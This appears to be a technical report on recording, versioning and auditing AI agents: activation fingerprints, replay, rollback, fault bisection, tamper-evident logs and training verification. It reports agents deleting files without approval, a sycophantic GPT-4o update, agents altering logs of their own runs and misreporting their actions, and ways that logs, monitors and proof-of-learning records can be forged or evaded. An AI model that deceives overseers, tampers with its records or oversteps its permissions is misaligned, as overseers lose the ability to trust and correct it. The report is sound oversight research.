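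Developers can save a fingerprint of the activations instead of the activations themselves, then check recomputed activations against it. *DiFR* puts the usual size at 5 to 20 bytes per token, or 10 to 40 GB a day for the example agent. A match is evidence that this checkpoint produces these activations when it processes this text, but it does not show that the model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could write anything and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. Checking the tokens against the saved seed makes this kind of faking much harder, because with that seed the model could plausibly have produced only a few tokens at each position.

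Using the wrong context can cause larger errors than rounding. Sinha labels every activation according to whether it came from the exact text the model received or from a prompt reconstructed from saved fields. If the two differ, a pattern in the activations may come from the reconstruction. Early in the project, the prompts for capturing activations included the agent's proposed tool call and details of the attack, which inflated the results until Sinha removed them. In a later test, a probe separated attacked cases from clean ones almost perfectly with either kind of prompt. But those cases came from a benchmark with regular templates, and a long run in which the harness had summarised the context several times would be harder to reconstruct.

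Even the exact text is not enough to reproduce an agent's behavior if the server was using stale cached activations. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) documents this problem. Replaying the text rebuilds the cache, so an investigator would see a well-behaved agent.

### Reruns with changed tools and hosted models

A rerun also depends on the agent's tools. A web page may have changed since the original run, and repeating a tool call could delete real files a second time. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this by saving the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. During a rerun, the software can use the saved output for any of these steps and execute the rest again.

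In one of six test incidents, a trading tool treats a dollar amount as a number of shares, so a request to sell about $1,000 of stock becomes a sale of about $190,000. To replay the incident, the software returns the model's recorded order and runs the trading code live, so a developer can check whether a new limit would have blocked the sale. If the software also returned the trading tool's recorded result, the test would fail whether or not the developer had fixed the code. Recording each call took a median of 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB. All six incidents used a fixed script in place of the model, so they do not show how closely a live model would repeat its earlier output.

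A saved result is faithful only if it depends solely on the recorded input. A tool that reads a clock or a database breaks that condition, and any call that the developers forgot to mark runs live without warning. The rerun may also diverge from the recording. For example, if an investigator deletes a line from the example agent's notes, the agent may open a file that it never opened on Tuesday, and the record will have no result for that call. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends setting an explicit rule for such calls, and resetting the simulated environment between attempts if the tools can change it. When several agents work together, the same dependencies between their steps may allow more than one order of events, so *Repair or Resample?* (2026) saves the actual order of events as well as their contents.

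Customers who rent a model usually can't recompute anything, because they have no access to its weights or activations. Sinha notes that activations are unavailable for most agents built on frontier models. Customers can resend old requests if they have kept them in full, but the model behind the name may have changed. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compared five existing sources of agent traces and found that none kept the structured content needed to resend requests word for word. Its own format keeps the full messages, tool definitions and settings, and its public release covers 241,674 model calls. With that much detail, a provider that had kept the right checkpoint could replay a run for a customer.

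### Four policies for choosing when to record

*Recording everything* is practical for text but unrealistic for activations. The example agent's text takes up 8 GB a day, so its developers have little reason to discard any run's tokens. But even a complete transcript of messages and tool calls can omit what the harness did between model calls, such as summarising the context or merging two notes.

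*Recording a random share* of runs is useful for estimating how often something happens, because the sample does not depend on anyone's idea of what looks suspicious. It is poor for investigating a particular incident, since a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including the run that deleted the files. If 10 of the day's 100,000 runs misbehave, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a false note written in one run causes harm in another, a 5% sample includes both runs only 0.25% of the time. Sampling also does not solve the storage problem, since every layer's activations for 5% of runs still come to 413 TB a day.

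*A rolling buffer* holds the most recent state and overwrites the oldest until an alert freezes it. An hour of activations from every layer takes up about 344 TB, and an hour of KV cache about 43 TB. In OpenAI's test of its new safeguards on the Hugging Face attack, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape, so an hour-long buffer would still have held the state from the escape. A buffer that short would not help with a false note from three weeks ago, and if no alert goes off, it eventually overwrites everything it held. Buffers are most useful for state that a replay cannot recover, such as the actual contents of the server's cache.

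*Recording at every transfer of state* means the harness writes a short entry whenever information moves between the context, the memory and the outside world. Shah and Kathrotia define eight such moments: reading an observation, assembling the context, compaction, writing to memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back and delegating to another agent. Each entry records what went in, what came out, where it came from and which checks the harness ran. At compaction, for example, the entry lists which of the user's constraints the summary kept.

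*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such an entry could reveal. Users gave an email agent side instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". The agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 of 100 sessions after it. A log of tool calls would contain the deletions but not the loss of the instruction.

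Shah and Kathrotia compared their method with simpler logs on 240 runs, half of which contained deliberate faults. Full transfer records detected 98.3% of the faulty runs without flagging any of the others. A log of only tool calls detected 16.7%. Standard tracing, which records model and tool calls with their timings, detected 23.3% but flagged 35% of the runs that had no fault. Removing the links that show where each piece of content came from reduced the share of faults that the researchers could trace to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%.

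This comparison probably makes transfer records look better than they are, because the same researchers designed the records and chose the faults, all of which occurred at transfers the records cover. They have not yet tested the method widely on live agents. An agent may also find a channel that the harness does not log, and checks that look only for missing names and identifiers will miss a constraint that a summary has weakened by rewording it. The entries mostly contain hashes and labels, so an investigator still needs to get the full text from elsewhere. The entries are small, though, averaging 524 bytes. With three transfers per decision, the example agent would produce about 8 GB of them a day, as much as its tokens take up.

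Developers can measure such gaps by recording some of the same activity independently. Vispute and Kadam propose intercepting tool messages, shell commands and file changes outside the agent's control, then comparing them with the agent's account. For example, an agent might report a search in Montreal when its request specified Ashburn. Each run receives a score based on invented calls, hidden calls and mismatched inputs. The comparison cannot establish whether the agent's stated reasons were its real ones.

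### A schedule for the example agent

| State | Routine saving | Extra save |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, seeds, tool results and fingerprints | Every run | None needed |
| Transfer records, including memory edits | Every transfer | None needed |
| Prompt, tools and harness | Every release | Any emergency change |
| Weights | Every night | Any update outside the nightly cycle |
| Full training state | Every week | Before a change to the reward rules or data filters |
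| One layer's activations at each decision | Rolling 30 days | Freeze after an alert |
| KV cache | Rolling hour | Freeze after an alert |

Apart from the two rolling buffers, this comes to about 1.7 TB a day, nearly all of it weights and training state. How long to keep it depends partly on the law.

The single layer of activations is the most debatable item to save, since a replay can recompute it. Storing it saves time in an emergency, and 30 days of activations take up about 4.9 TB. Sinha's main experiments used one layer of a 28-layer model, read at the last token before each decision. An earlier test on synthetic cases gave strong results at all four layers tried. But better tools may need other layers, so the stored activations cannot replace the checkpoint.

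The developers should also replay 100 randomly chosen runs every day and compare the fingerprints. At the prices above, this costs about $5, and it would expose a missing prompt or an unrecorded software update while someone can still correct the records.

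## Versioning the agent and returning to an earlier version

After a year on this schedule, the example agent's developers would have 365 checkpoints. If one run in ten also edits the agent's notes, they would have a log of about 3.7 million edits. To explain a particular deletion, they first have to work out which checkpoint and which state of the notes produced it. The date may not be enough to identify them, because a nightly update can reach some servers an hour before others, and developers often test a second version on a small share of users.

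### The contents of a version record

A version record solves this problem by identifying every component by its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file produces an entirely different 64. (Hashes also help to protect records against alteration.) For the run that deleted a customer's test files on Tuesday, 6 October 2026, the record might look like this, with invented hashes cut to a few characters:

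| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | 9f2c…e1, in service from 6 October |
| Parent of these weights | 41ab…07, in service from 5 October |
| Data behind the update | 61,200 rated runs, c3d0…9a; reward rules, 77e1…b5; data filters, 0b5f…3c |
| Prompt and sampling settings | d81e…44, temperature 1 |
| Tool definitions | 5a07…c2, 14 tools |
| Harness code | e6f3…18, release 212 |
| Memory | 2be9…70, after edit 2,786,041 |
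| Parent of this memory | b40d…5f, after edit 2,786,040 |
| Source of the last edit | Run 60,388 of 6 October |
| Chip and serving software | Chip type; software build, 83c6…d9 |

Many records use labels instead. Vispute and Kadam's sample record for an agent that diagnoses database failures identifies the agent as "rca-v2.4.1", the model as "codex-5.3" and the prompt as "rca-prompt-v7.2". Labels are easier to read, but someone can edit a prompt and forget to change its label, leaving two different agents with the same name. The record also lists who delegated the task and what the agent had permission to read. The example agent's developers should record these details too, because the same weights and prompt can do more damage with wider permissions.

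The parent entries matter most after a rollback. If the developers restore Monday's weights on Wednesday, Wednesday night's update descends from Monday's version, not Tuesday's. An investigator who sorted the versions by date would look for the cause of a later fault in Tuesday's version, which contributed nothing to it.

Hashing 810 GB at 2 GB per second takes only about seven minutes a night, and a one-kilobyte record for each of the day's 100,000 runs adds only 100 MB. Changes during a run are harder to handle. A run that starts just before the nightly update may use two sets of weights, and one run may edit the notes while another is under way. The harness should therefore attach the current hashes to each request to the model, or log when any of them changes.

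### Versioning weights and versioning memory

Developers update an agent's weights all at once, on their own schedule, while the agent changes its notes a line at a time, whenever it writes something. If the notes file is 20 kilobytes and the agent edits it 10,000 times a day, saving a full copy after each edit takes 200 MB a day. Developers can therefore store every version of the notes, but only one set of weights a night.

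Removing one lesson from the notes is also much easier than removing it from the weights. To drop Tuesday's training and keep Wednesday's, the developers would have to restore Monday's training state and train again on Wednesday's data alone. Tuesday's training would still affect the result, because Wednesday's feedback came from people using an agent that already had Tuesday's update.

*Springdrift* keeps an agent's configuration, memory, logs and data formats in one folder under Git, the version-control program most software developers use. By default it saves a version of the folder, called a commit, every five minutes. An operator can restore the folder from any commit, or list which facts, past cases and safety decisions appeared between two commits. The memory and log files grew to only 41.3 MB in 23 days, but this was one instance with one operator, so it is unclear how well the method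 would work for an agent that does 100,000 runs a day.

The folder does not contain weights, because *Springdrift* calls models that other companies host. Restoring the folder therefore brings back the agent's notes but not necessarily its behaviour. The notes may also work differently, because *Springdrift* halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days and calculates this when it reads the fact. If an operator restores a commit from 30 days ago, the agent will have half as much confidence in each fact as it had then, unless the operator also sets back the clock.

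LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves a narrower range of state more often. According to its developer, LangChain, it takes a snapshot, called a checkpoint, after every step of a run. These checkpoints contain messages, tool results and program variables instead of weights. LangChain says long-term memory, such as a user's preferences, belongs in a separate store that checkpoints don't cover. A developer who returns a conversation to an earlier checkpoint may therefore leave the agent with everything it has since written to that store.

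LangGraph can also lose snapshots. In its fastest setting, it saves only when a run ends, so a crash during the first run of a new conversation leaves no record of that run. Even in the most durable setting, a crash can lose the most recent snapshots. Overseers should check which setting is in use, since they will probably want to examine the runs that crashed.

An easier alternative to restoring memory is to tell the agent to ignore whatever it learned after a certain point. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches, using a system that copies an agent's whole memory at every write. An agent took in a long series of conversations, then had to answer questions as if the later ones had never happened. Its answers were scored by how far their wording overlapped with the correct ones. With a small Llama model, the agent scored 2.3% with the instruction alone and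 36.1% with its earlier memory restored. It scored 19.3% when it had both the instruction and the entire history in front of it. The 19.3% is probably the fairer comparison, because the 2.3% may partly reflect missing text. Larger models may follow such an instruction better, but these results are a reason not to rely on it.

Su and colleagues also let users describe the earlier state they wanted in ordinary language. On the same conversations, the system picked exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time, so an operator should select a version by its identifier in the version record.

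*ChronoMem* deletes all the later versions after a rollback, which is bad for oversight because those versions are the evidence of what went wrong. *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a better procedure in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The software stops showing the undone requests to the model but keeps them in the log.

Even a full set of snapshots may not show where a memory came from. Ding and colleagues conclude that audit and rollback both fail when nobody recorded the origin of each memory. In one scenario, the example agent reads a web page on 10 September that describes test files as disposable, and makes a note of it. A week later the harness merges that note with twenty others into a list of working habits. On 6 October the agent deletes the customer's files. If the merged list does not cite its sources, an auditor cannot trace the deletion to the web page, and the developers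 cannot find the other notes that drew on it. They could restore the memory of 9 September, but they would not know that this is the right date, and they would lose about 260,000 later edits. A transfer record of the merge would solve both problems.

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 88 deal with audit and only 27 offer any form of rollback. Those 27 include work on restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think the total probably understates work on restoring facts, which is the easiest of the three, and overstates work on undoing outside effects. The counts cover published research, so commercial products may do better or worse.

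### Finding the version that introduced a fault

Suppose the example agent now deletes files without approval in 5% of a fixed set of test tasks, and the version from a year ago did so in 1%. The developers can find out when the rate rose by testing only nine of the 365 nightly versions. They start with the version from night 183. The rate rose later if that version behaves like the old one, and had already risen if it behaves like the current one. They then test the middle version of the remaining half, and so on. Each test rules out about half of the remaining versions, so nine tests reduce the 365 candidates to one. Programmers use the same method, called bisection, to find the change that broke a piece of code.

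Broken code often fails every time, but this fault appears in only a few runs out of a hundred, so each test takes many runs. The usual standard is 5% significance, which means that two versions with the same fault rate will appear to differ 5% of the time, and 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution, and the number of runs per version is

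$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{(0.05 - 0.01)^2} \approx 280$$

In 280 runs, the developers would expect about 3 unapproved deletions from a sound version and 14 from a faulty one. Nine tests of 280 runs each, plus 280 runs of the year-old version for comparison, come to 2,800 runs. Testing every version would take more than 100,000. The 2,800-run search would cost a few hundred dollars in computing at the prices in the previous section, with generation three to five times slower than replay.

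The usual standard is too loose for a search like this, because one wrong result puts every later test in the wrong half. Each test of a faulty version has a 20% chance of missing the fault. If about half of the nine tests are of faulty versions, the chance that all nine results are right is about one in three. To be 95% sure of the answer, the developers would need roughly 900 runs per version. A safeguard that takes fewer runs is to retest the version the search picked out and the one before it, with several hundred new runs each, and repeat the search if they don't differ.

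Halving also depends on the fault persisting once it appears. Suppose the example agent deletes files between nights 60 and 150, stops, and starts again on night 300. The version from night 183 passes the test, so the developers rule out the first half of the year and eventually identify night 300. That night's update did bring the fault back, but the agent first learned to delete files from the data for night 60, which the developers never examine.

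A gradual change causes a different problem. If the rate rises evenly from 1% to 5% over 100 nights, each update adds 0.04 percentage points, and telling two neighbouring nights apart would take a million or more runs of each version. The search will still end at a particular night, even though that night's update added no more than the others. Developers can guard against both problems by testing every thirtieth version first. These twelve tests show roughly how the rate changed over the year, and five more are enough to search the month in which it rose. The tests may still miss episodes shorter than a month.

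Some faults come and go because they depend on something besides the weights, such as a particular note. The tests should use the notes, prompt and harness from the time of the fault and vary only the weights. If the year-old weights delete files just as often under those conditions, the developers should search the versions of the notes or the harness instead. They can search memory by halving too, which takes only 22 tests for 3.7 million edits. But halving assumes that a fault persists once it appears, and this is especially likely to be false for notes because the agent keeps merging, rewriting and deleting them.

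### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to return ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o, its main model at the time. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

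The full rollback took around 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The hypothetical safety case for the example agent included a commitment to return to the earlier version within an hour. OpenAI's experience suggests that an hour would be optimistic for a large service, and that developers should also have a tested prompt change ready as a quicker, partial remedy.

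A record of only the model's name would have been little use that week. Between Thursday and Tuesday, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to the old version, the new version, the new version with a changed prompt, and the old version again. A transcript from Monday could have come from either set of weights. Fortune (2025) reports that a well-known hacker claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. But the weights had also changed, so comparing prompts could not show which change was responsible.

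According to OpenAI's review, its automated tests before release, including tests of behaviour, had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression.

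Without a sycophancy test, OpenAI also could not have searched its old versions for the problem, because it would have had no measure on which to compare them. Once someone writes the test, saved versions can be compared. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and if it kept them, it could run a new sycophancy test on each to see whether the problem had been growing.

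Finding the faulty update did not explain why it was faulty. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later review, OpenAI said it had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

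Separating such causes is expensive because it requires training many versions of the model. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions. OpenAI already had two of these, the old version and the new one, but would have had to train the other six, and the update contained more than three changes. A version record can list every change that might have contributed, but finding out which ones did still requires retraining the model.

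### What a rollback leaves in place

OpenAI found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Its review describes restoring the model but does not mention memories ChatGPT stored while the faulty version was in use.

This gap can undo the rollback of an agent that writes its own notes. Suppose Tuesday's weights make the example agent more inclined to delete test files, and after a few successful runs it writes a note recommending this. On Wednesday the developers restore Monday's weights. The agent loads the note, follows it and deletes more files. The election experiment in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* suggests that a single note can be enough to cause this. Before declaring a fault fixed, the developers should test each day's weights with each day's notes. If Monday's weights misbehave only with Tuesday's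 notes, they need to restore Monday's notes too.

The fault can also return through training, because the feedback on Tuesday's runs is still in the training data after the rollback. If users gave high ratings to runs in which the agent tidied away test files, Wednesday night's training may teach the restored version to do the same. The developers need to remove or re-examine that feedback before training resumes, which they can do only if the data records which version produced each run.

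Copies are harder to find because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a single stored fact may also exist in raw logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, shared memories and learned procedures. They describe a repair method that withdraws everything derived from a bad source and restores an item only after checking it. This method requires a record of which items came from which sources, and summarising often destroys that record. *ChronoMem* restores its own memory in one operation, but it updates any outside search index afterwards and does not guarantee that update, so the index may still contain memories from after the restore point.

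Other agents may have copies too. If the example agent passed its note about test files to a code-review agent on Tuesday, restoring the first agent doesn't remove the note from the second, which may later write it back into the memory they share. The developers would need a log of what each agent sent, and would have to repair every recipient before any of them started sharing memories again.

Most of these tools are not designed to reverse what an agent did to the outside world. Google ADK leaves external systems to the developer, and its rewind does not restore state that belongs to a user or to the whole application. Anthropic's Agent SDK can rewind file changes, but it does not track changes made through shell commands or to remote files. If the example agent deleted the customer's files with a shell command, the customer would need a separate backup to recover them.

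A restored agent can also repeat an action. If the developers restore the example agent to a point just before it ordered more server capacity, it has no memory of the order and may place it again. LangChain warns that an agent built with LangGraph calls the model and outside services again when it resumes from a snapshot, and may get different results. A supplier's system might reject an exact duplicate, but it may miss the second order if the model words it differently or gives it a new reference number. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. Ding and colleagues argue that the harness should record irreversible actions and, after a restore, return the recorded result instead of repeating the call.

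Restoring an old state can also undo changes that people wanted to keep. A memory saved on Monday may include a password that the developers revoked on Tuesday, or personal details that a customer has since asked them to delete. The developers should keep permissions and deletion requests outside the state they roll back, and apply the current ones before the restored agent handles its first task.

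## Protecting the record against alteration, theft and misuse

Like permissions and deletion requests, the log of what the agent did belongs outside the agent's own state, somewhere the agent cannot write. Agents have sometimes altered the records of their own runs. An investigator who finds a log in a folder that the agent could edit therefore has to establish that the log is genuine before relying on it. Moving the log further from the agent reduces the number of people and programs that could tamper with it:

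| Where the record is | Who could alter it unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The agent's own files | The agent, and anyone who manipulates it |
| A log that the harness keeps on the same machine | Anyone who takes over the machine, including an agent that exceeds its permissions |
| A log on a separate server | The server's administrators |
| The same log, with its hashes sent regularly to an honest outside auditor | Nobody, for entries made before the last hash went out |

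In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the harness writes every entry, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. An attacker can write "approved by the user" into a web page, so the harness should label text by the tool call that fetched it and ignore any claims the text contains about itself. The design assumes that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator does not rewrite the log. These assumptions are reasonable for a developer watching its own agent, but not for an outsider who doubts the developer.

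The timing of the harness's entries also matters, because an entry written after an action is no evidence that anyone checked the action beforehand (Sharif, 2026). Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft log format that is not yet a standard, therefore requires the software to record a refusal before the action would have run. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. The example agent would then have two entries for each deletion, one for the permission and one for the result. If an investigator found a permission without a result, they would know that the agent crashed, someone stopped it, or an entry is missing.

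### Hash chains and hash trees

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to it. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry $x_i$ gets a hash that also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, x_i)$$

The symbol ‖ means that two pieces are joined end to end. Suppose entry 500 records that the example agent deleted test files without approval, and someone changes "without approval" to "with approval". The hash of entry 500 changes, so it no longer matches entry 501. That person can recompute every later hash in seconds, but the last hash in the chain will then change too. The chain therefore reveals the change only if someone else has a copy of the original hash of entry 500 or a later entry. If the developers send the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, nobody can rewrite an entry more than an hour old without contradicting the auditor's copy.

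Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, stress that someone has to make the comparison. If a log's keeper knows that nobody will check a particular hash, they can change the entries behind it. Checking a chain is slow because an auditor verifying one entry needs everything between that entry and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach calculated that this could require 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events. The hash tree they designed needed about 3 kilobytes.

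Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses nearly the same tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, an experimental specification from 2021, give an example with seven entries, numbered 0 to 6. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left at the top. If $H_{01}$ is the hash that covers entries 0 and 1, an auditor who has the top hash and wants to check entry 3 needs only three others: $H_2$, $H_{01}$ and $H_{456}$. The check goes as follows:

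1. Hash entry 3 to get $H_3$.
2. Combine $H_2$ and $H_3$ to get $H_{23}$.
3. Combine $H_{01}$ and $H_{23}$ to get $H_{0123}$.
4. Combine $H_{0123}$ and $H_{456}$, and compare the result with the top hash.

If anyone has changed entry 3, the results will not match. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, proving one entry among a million takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A chain of the same length would need about half a million hashes on average, or about 16 megabytes.

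The example agent's harness writes about 15 million transfer records a day, or 5.5 billion a year. Proving that one of these is in the log takes 33 hashes, about a kilobyte. The harness adds an average of 174 entries per second, and Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 per second on a single processor core. Developers can keep such a log with Trillian, an existing program described in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*.

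The tree also lets an auditor check that nobody has changed earlier entries. Suppose the auditor saved the top hash, $H_{0123}$, when the log had four entries. When the log has seven, the auditor asks for $H_{456}$, combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new top hash. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. For a log of a million entries, this check takes at most 21 hashes.

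A dishonest log keeper could still show different versions of the log to different auditors. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem unsolved and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the hashes they have received, or that the log keeper make each hash public. The example agent's developers could publish the top hash every hour with almost no effort, and the hash would reveal practically nothing about the entries.

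### False and missing entries

A hash tree can show that an entry hasn't changed, but not that it was true when recorded. If a bug makes the harness record every deletion as approved, the proofs will all be valid even though the log is wrong. An action that nobody logged is just as hard to detect, because the software computes hashes only from the entries it receives, so a missing entry leaves no gap. A hash tree also can't stop the log keeper from destroying the whole log, so developers need copies held by other parties.

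Certificate Transparency partly solves the problem of missing entries. A log returns a signed receipt for each certificate, and web browsers can refuse a certificate without one, so anyone who wants a usable certificate has to log it. The example agent's file server could likewise refuse to delete anything unless the request includes a signed receipt from the log. If the server enforced this rule, every deletion through it would have a log entry. The rule would not cover deletions by another route, so the developers would still need the independent recording of tool messages and file changes that Vispute and Kadam propose.

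### Checking how a model was made

The version record for Tuesday's weights lists Monday's weights as the parent, along with 61,200 rated runs and a set of reward rules. A hash tree can show that nobody has changed this record since Tuesday, but it can't show that training on those runs produced those weights. An outsider could check by repeating the whole training, but that would take as much computation as the original and require the developers' data.

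Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of it. They wanted to help owners prove that they had trained a model, and to catch bad work when several parties share the training, but an overseer could use the method too. During training, the developer saves the weights every $k$ steps, along with the settings, a list of the data for each step and hashes of the data. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps and gets a new set, $W'_{t+k}$. Rounding makes an exact match unlikely, so the verifier accepts the record if the distance between the two sets is small enough:

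$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ has to be larger than rounding differences and much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. The verifier checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data to save computation. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

A year later, the same seven researchers and Congyu Fang reported that this was wrong. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), they produced false records that passed the check and took a fraction of the computation earlier forgeries had needed. The main difficulty is setting the tolerance. Nobody has a precise model of how rounding affects training, so a verifier cannot choose a value that reliably accepts genuine steps and rejects forged ones. Fang and colleagues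 concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how deep learning works.

The method also takes a lot of storage. Saving the full training state ten times during each nightly update would add 57 TB a day to the example agent's schedule, which otherwise takes up 1.7 TB. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the burden by putting the checkpoints from each pass through the data into a hash tree and recording only the top hash. The verifier then picks which segments to check, and the developer can discard the rest. Because the developer must submit the hash first, it cannot change the other segments after learning which ones the verifier picked.

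Later work focuses on the training data, which is often what an overseer most wants to know about. A model temporarily fits recent examples unusually well, so a checkpoint contains evidence of what it was just trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) based a test on this effect in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, and reported catching all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the test often misses undeclared data added to the declared data. For the example agent, it could miss feedback that rewards deleting files and appears nowhere in the version record.

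Liu and Sharma's own method records every update in a signed chain. Each entry covers the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, and the software repeats a random 1% of updates to check them. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the method almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. With the largest model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. But a 1% check is weaker for short training runs. If each update has an independent 1% chance of being checked, a single false update goes unchecked 99% of the time, and all of 300 false updates go unchecked about 5% of the time. Someone verifying a short nightly training run would need to check a much larger share of its updates.

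The practical version also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate or modify this program unnoticed, which is a strong assumption if the company has skilled engineers and a reason to cheat. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption, because they let someone prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. The obstacle is that these proofs are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one update of the example agent would take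 about 11 hours.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for a government to detect training that a developer has not disclosed. Each AI chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random times and record a hash of that copy where an inspector can find it. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a transcript that accounts for every hash they find. Shavit calculated that, among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample 771 a year for a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

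The proposal is a high-level design with several unsolved parts. It relies on a variant of proof-of-learning, so forged transcripts are a problem here too. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features, and chips cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit also says the system would not cover small training runs, including fine-tuning. At the usual six operations per weight per token, a nightly update on 61,200 of the example agent's runs takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, over 3,000 times fewer than in Shavit's example. Inspectors might therefore find the original training run but would not notice the nightly updates.

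For now, the developers could publish a hash of each night's data, rules and weights, and let an auditor repeat a few randomly chosen steps. This would catch honest mistakes and clumsy falsification, but a determined developer could probably still deceive the auditor.

### Theft of saved weights

An archive of checkpoints would be valuable to thieves as well as investigators. Someone who steals a checkpoint can run the agent without the developers' harness, so its permissions, monitors and approval rules no longer apply. The thief can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. The developers can't recall the copy, and Shavit notes that people can keep copying a model's weights undetected.

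Deleting old checkpoints gives limited protection against theft, because a thief needs only one checkpoint and the current version has to be available on the servers. Reducing the number of places that hold a usable copy helps more. Developers can encrypt archived checkpoints, keep the keys on a separate system and require two people to approve each use. Investigators can run a replay on secured machines and take away only the results.

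Because the file is so large, the developers can also protect it by limiting how fast data leaves the secured machines. Copying 810 GB takes less than two hours at one gigabit per second but more than nine days at one megabyte per second, which gives the developers time to notice. The limit would rarely hinder investigators, since a 20,000-token transcript is only about 80 kilobytes.

The archive also needs protection from the agent and its training software. An agent that can read its monitoring results may learn what the monitors miss, and the results could also enter training by accident, as models' written reasoning did at OpenAI. Developers should therefore store monitoring results where the training software cannot read them, and require approval for any exception.

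### Personal data and evidence

Transcripts and notes contain whatever users typed and whatever the agent opened, which for a coding agent may include customer databases and passwords. European data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. An investigator, however, would prefer to keep everything, because nobody knows in advance which run will matter.

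Tamper-evident logs seem to make this conflict worse, because deleting an entry breaks the proofs. The usual solution is to store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the log, so that developers can delete the text and leave the log intact. Sharif's draft adds a marker for each deletion and keeps a hash of the full original content. If a customer later produces a copy of a deleted conversation, an investigator can use the hash to check that the copy matches the original.

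Someone can still recover a short piece of text from its hash by trying every possibility. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second can try all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key, for the fixed identifiers in a log. Encryption can also make erasure easier. If developers encrypt each customer's text with a separate key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups.

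Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete log entries and still prove that nobody deleted too much. Each hash in the log's tree can carry a summary of the entries below it, such as their latest deletion date. Once that date has passed, the log keeper can remove everything below the hash, keeping only the hash and its date, and an auditor can still confirm that all the removed entries were due for deletion.

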